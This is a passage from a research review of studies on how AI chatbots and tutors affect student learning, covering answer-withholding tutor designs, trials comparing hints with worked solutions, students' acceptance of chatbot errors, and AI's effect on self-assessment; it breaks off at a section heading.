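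The task probably explains much of the difference. In mathematics, students learn mainly by solving problems, so copying an answer removes most of the practice. At Middlebury, the test covered facts and concepts that students could pick up by reading, including from ChatGPT's explanations. Students who had the AI write the essay missed some useful thinking, but they still had the rest of the 35 minutes to learn about the topic. However, AI does not always help people learn new material. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, which Contractor and Reyes cite, developers who had used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without it.

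The time students spend on the work also matters. The Middlebury students had little reason to finish early because they had to stay for most of the hour, whereas a student doing homework can stop as soon as the answers are in. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues in which the losses from AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as students without AI did as well as them in exams. Those who rushed may already have been less interested in the subject. In the Turkish trial, pupils practised in class for a set period and still did worse, so extra time does not help a student who only copies.

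Pupils in the Turkish trial also had a reason to copy, because their practice scores counted towards their grades. The Middlebury students earned lottery tickets for their essays, but also for every correct answer on the tests. They were familiar with AI, which more than 80% of students at the college already used, and they were strong students, with an average grade of 3.68 out of 4. In the July version of the paper, the gains tended to be larger among students with better grades and admission-test scores, much as Lehmann and colleagues found with beginners in Python.

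The control group's resources seem to matter less for the negative results. Pupils with a textbook and adults with a few worked solutions had limited help but still did better than people who had practised with a chatbot. In the proof course, however, students without early access could use whatever they liked outside exams, which makes a difference harder to detect.

The tests also differed in their questions and timing. The Turkish exam problems closely matched the practice problems, which favoured pupils who had worked through those problems themselves. The Middlebury tests used multiple-choice questions, which a student can often answer after reading a good explanation. The trials by Bastani and Liu tested people within minutes of taking the AI away, so some of the loss could be the shock of working alone again, and it might fade. However, Liu and colleagues cite one 2025 trial, by Barcaui,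 in which undergraduates who had done coursework with AI showed a lasting loss.

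## Does giving hints instead of answers prevent the harm?

In the Turkish trial, the tutor that held back answers avoided the loss that plain GPT-4 caused, but its users learned no more than pupils with a textbook. Later trials give mixed results, partly because their comparison groups received very different things. Hints compare well with a chatbot that will do the whole exercise for the student, but a benefit is much harder to show over software that explains the right answer after the student has made an attempt.

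### How a tutor holds back the answer

The simplest way to stop a chatbot from giving the answer when a student asks for it is to forbid it in a prompt the student does not see. Li, Liu and Ye (2026), in *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?*, turned ChatGPT into a guided tutor with a prompt of about 200 words that told it to help students break a problem down, supply essential background and not give the final answer. Cao and colleagues' prompt for GPT-5 went further. It forbade the model to mention the answer and required it to ask, in under 120 words, at least two questions that would make the student think.

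A model that gets the problem wrong will also give bad hints, so designers often supply the solution in advance, as they did in Turkey. Cao and colleagues put the correct answer in the same prompt that told the model not to reveal it. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate setup in NUMI, a mathematics practice platform they built for research. One component compares pupils' replies with the steps of a stored solution. Another scores each message the tutor drafts, and a third rewrites the weak ones before the pupil sees them.

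Designers also need a rule for when to reveal more. In the older hint ladders, a student could click down to the answer without trying anything. Cao and colleagues showed students the answer only after a second wrong submission. In NUMI, a pupil who cannot start can press a button and choose between two possible first steps, one of which is a common mistake. For 1/2 + 1/3, the choices might be to add the tops and bottoms or to rewrite both fractions in sixths. The button then disappears until the pupil has attempted two more questions. After a wrong answer, the tutor names the likely misconception and goes through the solution, asking a question at each step.

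Finally, a designer can make progress depend on solving the next problem alone. Half of the NUMI pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before they could move on. Each question was new, so an answer a pupil had got the tutor to reveal was no use for the next one.

### How early and how much models reveal

Without such constraints, models tend to give away a lot. In the simulations by Teo and colleagues, four models usually stepped in before the simulated student had got far with a problem. For comparison, the researchers asked 50 online volunteers to act as teachers on 30 brain teasers. Half read the student's whole attempt before deciding whether and where to step in. The other half read the reasoning in short pieces, as the models did, and could send one message at any point. This second group stepped in on 74% of occasions, on average after seeing 74% of the reasoning,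 while the models stepped in on 94%, after seeing 24%.

Teo and colleagues also sorted the messages by how much of the solution they contained. The table covers the people and models who read the reasoning in pieces:

| What the message gave away | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The full solution | 5% | 14% |
| The answer without a full explanation | 5% | 5% |
| Nearly the whole solution | 30% | 45% |
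| The key idea | 27% | 31% |
| Less than that, such as a correction of one slip | 32% | 5% |

When the models were shown the finished attempt and told whether it was right, they stepped in less often, but about 96% of their messages still contained the key idea or more, compared with about 45% for volunteers who read the whole attempt first. Telling the models to step in only if truly necessary made little difference. The gap may be different in a mathematics lesson, because the volunteers were not trained teachers and it is hard to hint at a riddle's answer without spoiling it.

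When the models read the reasoning in pieces, 26% of their messages turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5% did the opposite. But the simulated student did no better on a related new problem afterwards. This is weak evidence about people, since the student only had the earlier episode in its prompt and does not learn as a person does. A more telling result is that, on the code-debugging problems, the student gained more from a message when it had to answer immediately than when it could go on reasoning, probably because many messages already contained the fix.

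### A guided chatbot against a plain one

Li, Liu and Ye tested their 200-word prompt in a randomised trial with 583 students in 12 analytics courses at Chinese universities. Students practised with a search engine, ordinary ChatGPT or the guided version. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4. Everyone then sat a paper exam with problems that matched the practice problems in topic, difficulty and format. *The Answer Machine*, a blog review of the paper, gives the main results as differences from the search-engine group:

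| Group | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | +7.1 points | −4.2 points |
| Guided ChatGPT | not given | +9.2 points |

The loss with ordinary ChatGPT repeats the Turkish result in a different country and with older students. The gain with the guided version goes beyond the Turkish result, and according to the review, students still showed that gain in an assessment some weeks later.

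The guided students spent about a minute and a half on each problem instead of a minute, asked follow-up questions 56.5% more often, and submitted work that was less similar to the model's text. Each extra minute of practice was associated with 4.3 more exam points in the guided group, but with no improvement in the group using ordinary ChatGPT. Students decided how long to practise, so some of that link may come from more motivated students practising longer.

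Students rated the guided version as more useful but used the ordinary version 12.9% more. A school that offers a guided tutor should therefore expect some students to use ordinary ChatGPT as well.

Nobody can control which chatbot students use at home, so some researchers train the students instead of changing the model. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes a randomised trial in an introductory programming course at a North American university, where brief instruction led students to write prompts better suited to learning. Amanlou and colleagues tracked students' unaided scores over a four-week summer course in statistics. One group practised without AI, one used gpt-4o-mini freely, and one used the same chatbot with a slide-based introduction and weekly reminders. The third group learned to treat the model as a tutor that makes mistakes, to ask for one step at a time and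 to check what it wrote.

The training changed how students used the chatbot. Students put the reasoning ahead of the final answer in every chat record from the trained group, compared with 22% of records from the group with free use. Behaviours that take more effort were less common in the trained group, where 26% of records showed active practice, such as students testing themselves, and 41% showed students questioning the model's replies.

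The table shows average scores out of 100. Students took the quiz and the final exam without help.

| Group | Last practice assignment | Last weekly quiz | Final exam, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.5 | 50.1 | 56.0 |
| Free use | 66.0 | 56.8 | 56.2 |
| Trained use | 51.8 | 73.3 | 70.4 |

The trained group's 14-point lead in the final exam could easily be due to chance, because the analysis includes only 37 of the 57 students who enrolled. The researchers also balanced the groups by hand instead of assigning students at random. Then, before looking at the later scores, they regrouped four students by how they had actually used the chatbot. Two trained students who ignored the rules moved to the free-use group, and two free-use students who behaved as if trained moved the other way. Students who follow study advice are probably more conscientious, so this regrouping may by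 itself have raised the trained group's average.

### Guidance against a worked solution

The NUMI trial was a harder test because the comparison group also received good help. In March 2026, almost 7,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 (roughly ages 11 to 14) used the platform for one mathematics lesson in Hamilton County, Tennessee. All had short videos, practice questions and worked solutions. The software randomly gave half of them the AI tutor as well, and separately put half of them under the three-in-a-row rule. Pupils without the tutor saw the worked solution as soon as they made a mistake. About a week later, 6,327 pupils took a four-question test, with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on a topic that only other pupils had practised.

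The tutor helped most after mistakes. Among pupils under the three-in-a-row rule, those with AI got the next attempt after a mistake right about 40% of the time, compared with 32% for those without it. Pupils with AI needed an average of 2.2 attempts to get back to a correct answer, while the others needed 3.2. But it took them longer, about 8.2 minutes instead of 5.3, because the tutor led them through the solution with questions. As a result, fewer pupils with AI reached the fifth question (58% compared with 68%).

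These figures compare only pupils who made mistakes, and the tutor affected which pupils those were, because some avoided a mistake by pressing the button for a first step. Oreopoulos and colleagues estimated that the button explained most of the advantage after a mistake on the first question. After a mistake on the second, accounting for the button reduced the advantage from 9.4 percentage points to 5.9, which was still significant, so the step-by-step guidance probably had some effect of its own.

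Little of this remained a week later. On the question that matched the first exercise, 40.2% of pupils with the tutor and the rule answered correctly, compared with 37.0% of those with the rule alone. This gain of about three points was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065), and it was the largest of several comparisons on the delayed test. The two groups scored the same on the matching question from the topic they had not practised, as one would expect if the tutor had taught them something specific to the topic they had.

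Averages for all four groups make the gain look less secure:

| Group | Correct on practised topic | Correct on unpractised topic |
|---|---|---|
| Neither AI nor the rule | 39.0% | 33.6% |
| The rule only | 37.0% | 32.2% |
| AI only | 37.0% | 32.3% |
| AI and the rule | 39.2% | 33.1% |

Pupils with both the tutor and the rule did almost exactly as well as pupils with neither. The benefit of AI appears only in comparison with pupils who had the rule alone, who did slightly worse than those who could move on when they liked. Oreopoulos and colleagues think the tutor and the rule work best together. The results could equally mean that each did slight harm on its own that the other cancelled, or that all four groups learned about the same amount.

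The rule did not improve learning, even though pupils without AI practised for almost seven minutes longer under it, and the share of them who got three answers in a row right in the first exercise nearly doubled, from 30% to 58%. A streak of three is easy to reach by persistence. A pupil with a 50% chance of getting each question right will have such a streak within ten questions about half the time, and pupils under the rule without AI averaged almost ten questions.

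Oreopoulos and colleagues also report that the tutor raised scores in the harder topics from 44.0% to 49.9% but made no difference in the easier ones. This fits the idea that hints matter most when students are stuck. However, pupils without AI scored much lower on the supposedly easier topics (29.9%) than on the harder ones, so it is not clear that the labels describe how hard the test questions were.

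The trial may also underestimate the tutor's effect. It lasted only one lesson, and the website was slow on some days. The delays would have affected the tutor more than the page with a worked solution, because the tutor exchanges messages with pupils. The test had only four questions, so it was poorly suited to detecting small gains.

### When the explained answer did better

Cao and colleagues found the clearest evidence against hints. They recruited American college students online, with an average age of 32, and analysed data from 199 of them. Participants learned about the multimedia principle, which holds that people learn better from words with pictures than from words alone. They did 13 exercises, eight of them multiple-choice, and got a comment from GPT-5 after each submission.

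Everyone had to attempt an exercise before receiving any help. One group then got direct feedback, which immediately gave the correct answer and explained why it was right and why the participant's own answer was wrong. The other group got layered feedback, which began with encouragement, advice and questions to think about. They got the explained answer only if they failed again.

On the 20-point test afterwards, the layered group averaged 10.40 and the direct group 11.24, after adjustment for pre-test scores (p = 0.02). The gap is about 0.3 standard deviations, larger than the loss from plain GPT-4 in Turkey. Practice time does not explain the gap, since both groups took about half an hour. Yet participants found layered feedback more encouraging (4.39 against 3.95 on a five-point scale) and felt more independent with it (3.67 against 3.32), though they also reported more mental effort.

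Participants in the experiment by Cao and colleagues put more effort into understanding the layered comments but learned less, which is a warning against using effort as a stand-in for learning. A common worry about generous help is that it reduces engagement, as in the title of a study of AI-supported note-taking that Teo and colleagues cite, *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2025).

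To find out why, Cao and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which splits a treatment's effect into routes that pass through something the researchers measured, and a remainder. Each route's contribution is the treatment's effect on the measure multiplied by the strength of the association between that measure and test scores among participants who were otherwise alike. For example, layered feedback raised the encouragement rating by 0.45, and each extra point of encouragement was associated with 0.50 more points on the test, so this route contributes 0.45 × 0.50, or about +0.22 points.

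| Route | Change due to layered feedback | Test points per unit | Contribution to test score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling encouraged | +0.45 | +0.50 | +0.22 | 0.01 to 0.47 |
| Feeling independent | +0.35 | +0.14 | +0.05 | −0.13 to 0.25 |
| Mental effort | +0.67 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.17 to 0.10 |
| Exercises with three or more submissions | +0.57 | −0.33 | −0.19 | −0.37 to −0.04 |
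| All four routes together | | | +0.07 | −0.25 to 0.39 |
| Remainder | | | −0.90 | −1.62 to −0.16 |
| Total effect | | | −0.83 | −1.55 to −0.12 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that encouragement helped and repeated submissions hurt, probably because participants hurried through the first comment to reach the answer, as students did with the older hint ladders. By their figures, these two effects roughly cancel out, so the analysis leaves the entire loss unexplained.

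The individual routes are also doubtful. The researchers randomly assigned the feedback, but not how encouraged people felt or how often they resubmitted. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the test, so those who thought the test had gone well may have remembered the comments more kindly. A third submission also means different things in the two groups. With direct feedback, it means that a participant had seen the answer and still got the exercise wrong, while with layered feedback it was the normal path for anybody who needed the full explanation. People who need three tries are likely to find the material harder, whatever feedback they get. The analysis does not show that participants were rushing, because it leaves out the time between a comment and the next submission.

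A simpler explanation is that the layered group read fewer good explanations. Participants who found the right answer after a hint, perhaps by eliminating an option, never received the full explanation of why their first answer was wrong, while the direct group received it after every mistake. Cao and colleagues cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Van der Kleij and colleagues in which feedback with explanations had much larger effects than feedback that gave only a mark or the correct answer. They also think the first comments may have overloaded participants with questions and references to the slides.

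The experiment's design may have favoured direct feedback. The test came immediately afterwards, repeated the pre-test questions and mostly measured understanding of a single principle. Hints might do better on a later test or in a subject such as algebra, where students have to carry out a procedure themselves. Cao and colleagues suggest that encouraging feedback may suit more advanced thinking. This is still a hypothesis, and NUMI, which taught mathematics and tested pupils a week later, provides only weak support for it.

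The result does not contradict the trials in Turkey and China. An ordinary chatbot lets students get the answer before trying the problem, and a tutor that withholds the answer prevents this. Cao and colleagues required both groups to make an attempt, so withholding the answer only delayed the explanation. Their direct feedback is closer to a teacher's correction than to a chatbot that does the homework. On the present evidence, designers whose software already requires a genuine attempt have little reason to hide the explanation from a student who got the problem wrong.

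### Hints that say too little

A hint can also give too little information to be useful. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, tested this with 132 adults, all with university degrees, who solved logic puzzles. Each puzzle gave clues about the order of six objects. Participants worked alone for 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without optional help, then alone again for 8 minutes. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right. It revealed the position of one object in the low-information version and three in the high-information version. Participants could ask for help once per puzzle, which took a fifth of a point off their score if they solved it.

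Low-information help was no safer than high-information help. High-information help improved performance while it was available, and afterwards those participants did about as well as people who had never had help. Low-information help did not improve performance even while it was available. Afterwards, those participants placed fewer objects correctly per minute than the group without AI, although this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08).

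The low-information version sometimes revealed a position that the clues already gave, so it could interrupt a participant's reasoning without adding anything. It also gave away part of the answer, whereas a good hint points to a method. Seeing that object A goes first does not teach anyone how to combine clues. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against hints like these than against hints in general.

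Wu and colleagues also compared heavy users, who asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles, with people who never asked but had started at a similar level. In the final phase, the heavy users placed an average of 4.15 of the six objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for the non-users, and took about 37 seconds longer per puzzle. Light users did no worse than matched non-users. Participants chose how often to ask, so the cause of the difference is unclear, as in the studies of chat logs.

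Stronger students got more out of AI help in several of these studies. In the final phase, the gap between people who had started in the top and bottom halves was 2.6 correct objects per minute with high-information help and 1.5 without AI. In the Chinese trial, the guided chatbot's benefit grew by 6.6 exam points for each step up the scale of familiarity with the course. A student who has never understood common denominators may not be able to use a question about them and may need to see a worked solution first. Cao and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Heckler and Mikula in which explained answers helped most when students knew little beforehand.

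Weaker students may not notice that they are in this position. In the puzzle experiment, participants who started in the bottom half and received high-information help were more likely than stronger participants to say they had found a strategy (4.37 against 4.04 in the survey), even though they solved the puzzles at about half the speed.

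## Does AI feedback bias students' judgement of the task and of themselves?

The weaker puzzle solvers who believed they had found a strategy had misjudged themselves. Students can also misjudge the task, for instance by accepting a wrong solution because a chatbot wrote it. Researchers often call both over-reliance, but the two need different tests. They can test whether AI shifts students' answers by planting errors in the help and counting how many students catch them. To test whether AI inflates students' view of themselves, they have to compare the score each student expects with the score the student gets.

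### Accepting a chatbot's mistakes

In an early study, *Unreflected Acceptance* (2023), Krupp, Steinert and colleagues gave 39 students with a background in physics four problems adapted from the International Physics Olympiad. Twenty-seven students could use ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, and the other twelve could use Google. The researchers chose problems that ChatGPT could not solve directly but could partly help with.

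The students rated ChatGPT's answers as good, neutral or bad, and two physicists checked the same answers. Students rated 47% of the answers as good, but the physicists found only about 22% correct. Students rated 91% of the correct answers and 57% of the wrong ones as good. These last two figures seem to leave out neutral ratings, since otherwise they would imply that students rated more than 47% of all answers as good. The students could tell correct answers from wrong ones to some extent, but most of the answers they rated as good were wrong.

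About 62% of the final answers in the ChatGPT group came straight from the chatbot. That group averaged 1.04 points out of 12, against 1.83 for the search group. The scores are weak evidence that ChatGPT was worse than Google, because the groups were small and most of the search group took part online. The problems were also chosen to make the chatbot fail, so the 57% does not apply to ordinary homework.

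A chatbot's failure can also change what a student believes about the exercise. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes an experiment with tasks designed to make GPT-3.5 produce wrong code. One participant gave up after the chatbot failed several times, and the researchers warn that a chatbot may convince learners that the task itself is flawed. Another participant dismissed a correct solution after making a mistake when pasting it.

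In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make a specific factual error on the topic a learner was studying, whereas the errors in the studies above were the model's own. The 177 participants could check its replies in an online textbook or with a search engine. Each reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers offered a small bonus for reports.

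According to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens Institute of Technology, 2025), learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error. Learners whose chatbot made errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for a control group whose chatbot made none. The paper also reports that undetected errors harmed learning and lowered people's belief in their own ability.

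Some learners may have noticed an error and not reported it, so the 15% figure could be too low. The design was also quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the gap in practice scores is about 35 points, and it is hard to see what other difference could produce a gap that large.

Interviews and surveys suggested why so few learners caught the errors. Many checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which is a poor rule for beginners. A student who thinks that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 has no reason to check a chatbot that tells her to add the numerators and add the denominators. Lehmann and colleagues likewise argue that students are easy to deceive because they do not know the topic yet. Other learners assumed that the chatbot knew better, and learners who trusted it less more often reported its errors correctly.

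People with less experience of chatbots and people whose first language was not English were less likely to report errors. Errors lowered practice scores most among women and among learners who knew little about statistics beforehand. The study had 177 participants, so these subgroup differences are less certain than the overall result.

### Learning from the mistakes

*Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), which presents an AI teaching assistant, describes the argument that students might learn to think critically by noticing when a tutor's feedback is wrong. The paper still aims to keep errors to a minimum, on the view that most false feedback does no good.

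The strongest evidence for learning from errors comes from *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 252 learners solved 12 mathematics problems on a tutoring platform. The experiment randomly assigned them to accurate AI feedback, feedback with errors in half of the comments, feedback with errors in every comment, or no feedback. Learners who got accurate feedback improved more than those who got none. So did learners who got errors in every comment, although they took longer and were more confused. The group with errors in half of its comments did not improve significantly more than the group without feedback.

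Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners in the group with constant errors noticed them and thought harder as a result. Learners rated the feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising faulty comments. But these ratings do not measure how many errors each learner caught. Comments with errors can also contain useful steps, so some of the gain may have come from the correct parts. Learners answered the same questions before and after each lesson, so the result is a poor guide to how they would do on new problems.

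If catching errors caused the gain, learners with more prior knowledge should have benefited most from faulty feedback, since they were better at spotting it. Steinbach and colleagues found no such difference in learning. Their summary is also inconsistent about how useful learners found the feedback, with one sentence stating that they found the constantly wrong feedback the most useful and another that perceived usefulness fell as errors increased.

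The group with errors in half of its comments is closer to a real classroom, where most comments are right. A student who sees constant errors may quickly learn to work everything out for herself, while one who sees occasional errors has to judge each comment separately. The experiment did not test this explanation, and the missing gain in that group could also be due to chance.

In *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025), researchers warned students that an AI "Peer" could answer up to 40% of questions incorrectly. In a randomised trial with 165 students, those who discussed physics misconceptions with it scored 10.5 percentage points higher on a test afterwards than a control group that had discussed the history of physics. The Peer group therefore also had more practice on the tested material. Testing whether the errors themselves helped would require a third group using the same Peer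 without errors. Still, the trial suggests that students can learn from a chatbot they know is fallible.

*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) cites research in which students who corrected wrong worked examples understood concepts more deeply than students who saw only correct ones. But teachers normally tell students that such examples are wrong, whereas a chatbot presents its errors in the same confident tone as its correct answers.

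Some course designers now plant errors deliberately. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a system that let children build their own chatbots and secretly replaced some of the chatbots' replies with fluent but wrong ones. It did this only when a child's instructions were vague or inconsistent, which complicates comparing children who saw many errors with children who saw few.

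### Warnings and shorter replies

Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested such a notice with 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised systems of equations with a tutoring program in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints. Some pupils read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others were told only to read his messages carefully. The hints were the same for everyone, and all were correct because the researchers had written them in advance.

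The warned pupils asked for more hints, 1.09 per step compared with 0.75 (p = 0.02), which is surprising given that they had been told the hints might be wrong. They made about as many errors as the other pupils and took about as long. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that pupils may have wanted another hint to clarify one they doubted, or may have become less sure of themselves. They also acknowledge that more requests can be a sign of misuse. Many pupils missed the final test because classes were cancelled, so the study has no results for learning. The hints also contained no real errors for pupils to catch.

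*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested two changes to a chatbot that made errors. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved faulty logic, but did not lead them to consult other sources more. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed, partly because some learners used the chatbot less.

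If a chatbot hedges every reply, students can't tell which ones to check. A more useful chatbot would express doubt only when it was likely to be wrong. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* sets this as a design goal, so that the system indicates when it cannot determine whether a solution is correct.

### Bias or sensible trust

Changing one's mind after feedback is not a bias in itself. A student should give a lot of weight to a source that is usually right, and the size of a reasonable change can be calculated. Suppose she is 70% sure of her answer and a program marks it wrong. If the program judges right and wrong answers equally well, with accuracy a, her confidence should fall to

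0.7(1 − a) / [0.7(1 − a) + 0.3a].

| Program's accuracy | How sure she should be of her answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| 60% | 61% |
| 90% | 21% |
| 99% | 2% |

A student whose confidence drops to 21% is behaving sensibly if the program is 90% accurate, but she is biased towards the program if her confidence would drop that far whatever its accuracy. An experiment could distinguish sensible from biased reactions by asking students how sure they are before and after the feedback and randomly varying how often the feedback is right. Steinbach and colleagues varied the accuracy, and learners' ratings followed it at least roughly, which is some evidence against blind trust.

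Krupp and colleagues did not vary the chatbot's accuracy. Their students may have been used to a chatbot that was usually right and had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked problems it would fail. It could therefore have been reasonable to accept its first answer, but accepting more answers after several contradictory or implausible replies is harder to defend.

The calculation also assumes that the program is as good at recognising wrong answers as right ones, which may not be true of language models. *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, a 2026 benchmark, tested seven models as formal logic tutors on 10,836 pairs of solutions and feedback. The models were almost perfect when a student's step was the best possible one, but they too often approved incorrect solutions and rejected valid ones that were longer than necessary. Students therefore have reason to be more cautious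 about a mark of "correct".

For example, suppose a model approves 95% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If a student is 70% confident in her solution, the model's approval should raise her confidence to about 96%. If the model instead approved 60% of wrong solutions, its approval should raise her confidence only to about 79%. Few students could know how often their model approves wrong solutions.

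Students can be too trusting of people as well. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) compared how computer science students reacted to tutors they took to be human or AI. Students reported five mistakes by each kind of tutor. They rated a tutor lower after noticing a mistake but usually explained it away, and their reactions did not differ consistently between the two kinds. One student whose AI tutor had approved a wrong answer realised this only when the tutor showed model answers. The study has too few cases to rule out a difference, but it is a reason not to treat every accepted error as an effect specific to AI.

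*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) argues that people who overrate their own competence may also fail to rely on AI when they should. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*, Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026) found that inaccuracies in AI-written hints still influenced even students who had already written their own.

### Expected and actual scores

Someone working alone can usually learn something about her ability from the quality of her work. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that AI weakens this link, because a novice can now produce an essay that looks like an expert's. She may then take its quality as a sign of her own skill. Lehmann and colleagues saw something similar in their Python experiments, where students with a chatbot overrated how much they had learned.

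*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) compared people's estimates of their own scores with their actual scores. In two studies, American adults answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test and then estimated how many they had got right. The AI groups had to send GPT-4o at least one message per question. In the second study, the researchers added a group without AI and promised everyone a bonus for an accurate estimate.

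| Group | Estimated score | Actual score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with AI (246 people) | 16.5 | 13.0 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with AI (245 people) | 17.1 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI (207 people) | 13.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 |

People with AI overestimated their scores by nearly four points, and promising them a bonus did not change this. People without AI were just as far off, since AI raised actual and estimated scores by about the same amount. But the AI group's scores were closer to the maximum of 20, which left less room to overestimate, so its bias may have been slightly stronger than the equal gaps suggest.

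These estimates also concern what a person and GPT-4o achieved together. A better measure of whether participants overrated their own ability is the first study's question about how many problems they would solve without AI. The average answer was 11.6 both before and after the task. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who answered the same questions without AI scored 9.5 on average. Participants therefore seem to have overrated their unaided ability by about two points, but an hour or less with GPT-4o did not make this worse. The two-point estimate assumes that the two samples were similar, because participants never took an unaided test.

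Participants overrated the chatbot most. After the task, they estimated that it would get about 17.7 of the 20 questions right alone, but it averaged 13.65. The average estimate is slightly unreliable because some people seem to have entered impossible numbers, but it may help explain why participants estimated their own scores so highly. In the first study, 59% of participants described relying heavily on the AI, often by pasting in a question and taking its answer. If they believed that GPT-4o was nearly always right, they would expect to score well themselves.

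Participants were also poor at telling which answers were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence was 82 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones. Those who reported more technical knowledge of AI tended to overestimate their scores more, though the correlation was weak (0.21). Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an account of the research, attributes the problem partly to people stopping after one prompt.

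Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of low scorers to overrate themselves most, disappeared when people used AI. This conclusion depends on their statistical model. In both studies, the lowest-scoring quarter of AI users still overestimated their scores by more points than the highest-scoring quarter did.

*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known account of how AI affects students' self-monitoring. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as planning a task or checking whether one has understood it. In the paper, "metacognitive laziness" means depending on AI to do this work. In summer 2023, 117 university students spent two hours reading and writing an essay in English, their second language, and then an hour revising it. For the revision, each student had a GPT-4 chatbot, a human writing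 expert, a set of automatic checking tools or no extra help.

The GPT-4 group improved their essays by about two points more than any other group, including the group with the human expert. The four groups did not differ significantly on tests of what they had learned about the topic and whether they could apply it elsewhere. The chatbot was supposed to give advice without writing the essay, but some students pasted its example sentences into their essays to score well on the marking criteria.

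The evidence for laziness comes from records of clicks and keystrokes. Students with GPT-4 moved back and forth between the chat and their draft, while students with the human expert more often returned to the readings and compared their work with the task instructions. But students with GPT-4 looked at the instructions and marking criteria more often than students without help, and the groups did not differ in how much they planned or monitored their work. The records also cannot capture students' thinking during a chat. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no specific measure of laziness.

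Students who used GPT-4 felt no more capable than students without help, although they had improved their essays more. The two groups rated their competence at 2.77 and 2.78 respectively. The researchers did not ask students to predict their scores, so the study cannot show whether anyone was overconfident. Its evidence that AI gave students a false view of themselves is weaker than its evidence that they improved their essays without learning more.

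One experiment suggests that constant access to AI makes students' self-assessment less accurate. Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, had 105 students work on text comprehension. Students who could use AI only when a program allowed it judged their performance on the later test more accurately than students who could use it at any time. The students with restricted access also scored higher, so their more accurate judgement may partly reflect better learning.

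### More accurate models

Most of these results come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which made many more mistakes than current models. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British classrooms, reviewers found five factual errors in 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's tutoring model. In the Turkish trial, plain GPT-4 got about half of the practice problems wrong. The two figures are not directly comparable, because LearnLM's messages dealt with specific mistakes on prepared questions, and human tutors supervised the sessions.

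When errors are this rare, a student may have little reason to check. If checking a comment takes one minute and catches half of all errors, and each missed error leads to 20 minutes of confusion, then checking saves time only when more than one comment in ten is wrong. By this calculation, it is sensible to trust a tutor that errs once in 700 messages, but it was not sensible to trust plain GPT-4 in Turkey. The calculation leaves out whatever the student learns from checking.

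The errors that remain may be harder to catch. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined feedback on statistics exams and distinguished errors that students can easily spot from convincing explanations that are wrong. In one case, the model added birds and fish to a question about owners of cats and dogs, which would confuse a student but probably not mislead her. In eight others, it treated ordinal variables, which have a natural order, as if they had none. A student new to the term could easily learn the wrong definition. If better models mostly eliminate the obvious errors, students will see fewer signs that a chatbot can be wrong.

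Better models also change what counts as overconfidence. With GPT-4o, an estimate of 17 out of 20 was nearly four points too high. With a model that got 19 right, the same estimate would be too low for a student who copied its answers. But her score without the model would be no higher than before, so a more accurate chatbot widens the gap between her scores with and without it.

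## What happened when students wrote a hint before seeing the machine's?

One way to keep a chatbot's answer from overriding a student's judgement is to make her commit to her own answer first. Singh and colleagues tested this with a task in which students write hints instead of receiving them. A student gets a faulty program that somebody else wrote and writes a hint to help that person fix it without giving away the solution. To do this, she has to find the mistakes, guess which misunderstanding caused them and decide how much to reveal. The task is meant to help her learn and eventually to give other students useful hints.

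### Revising a hint from GPT-4

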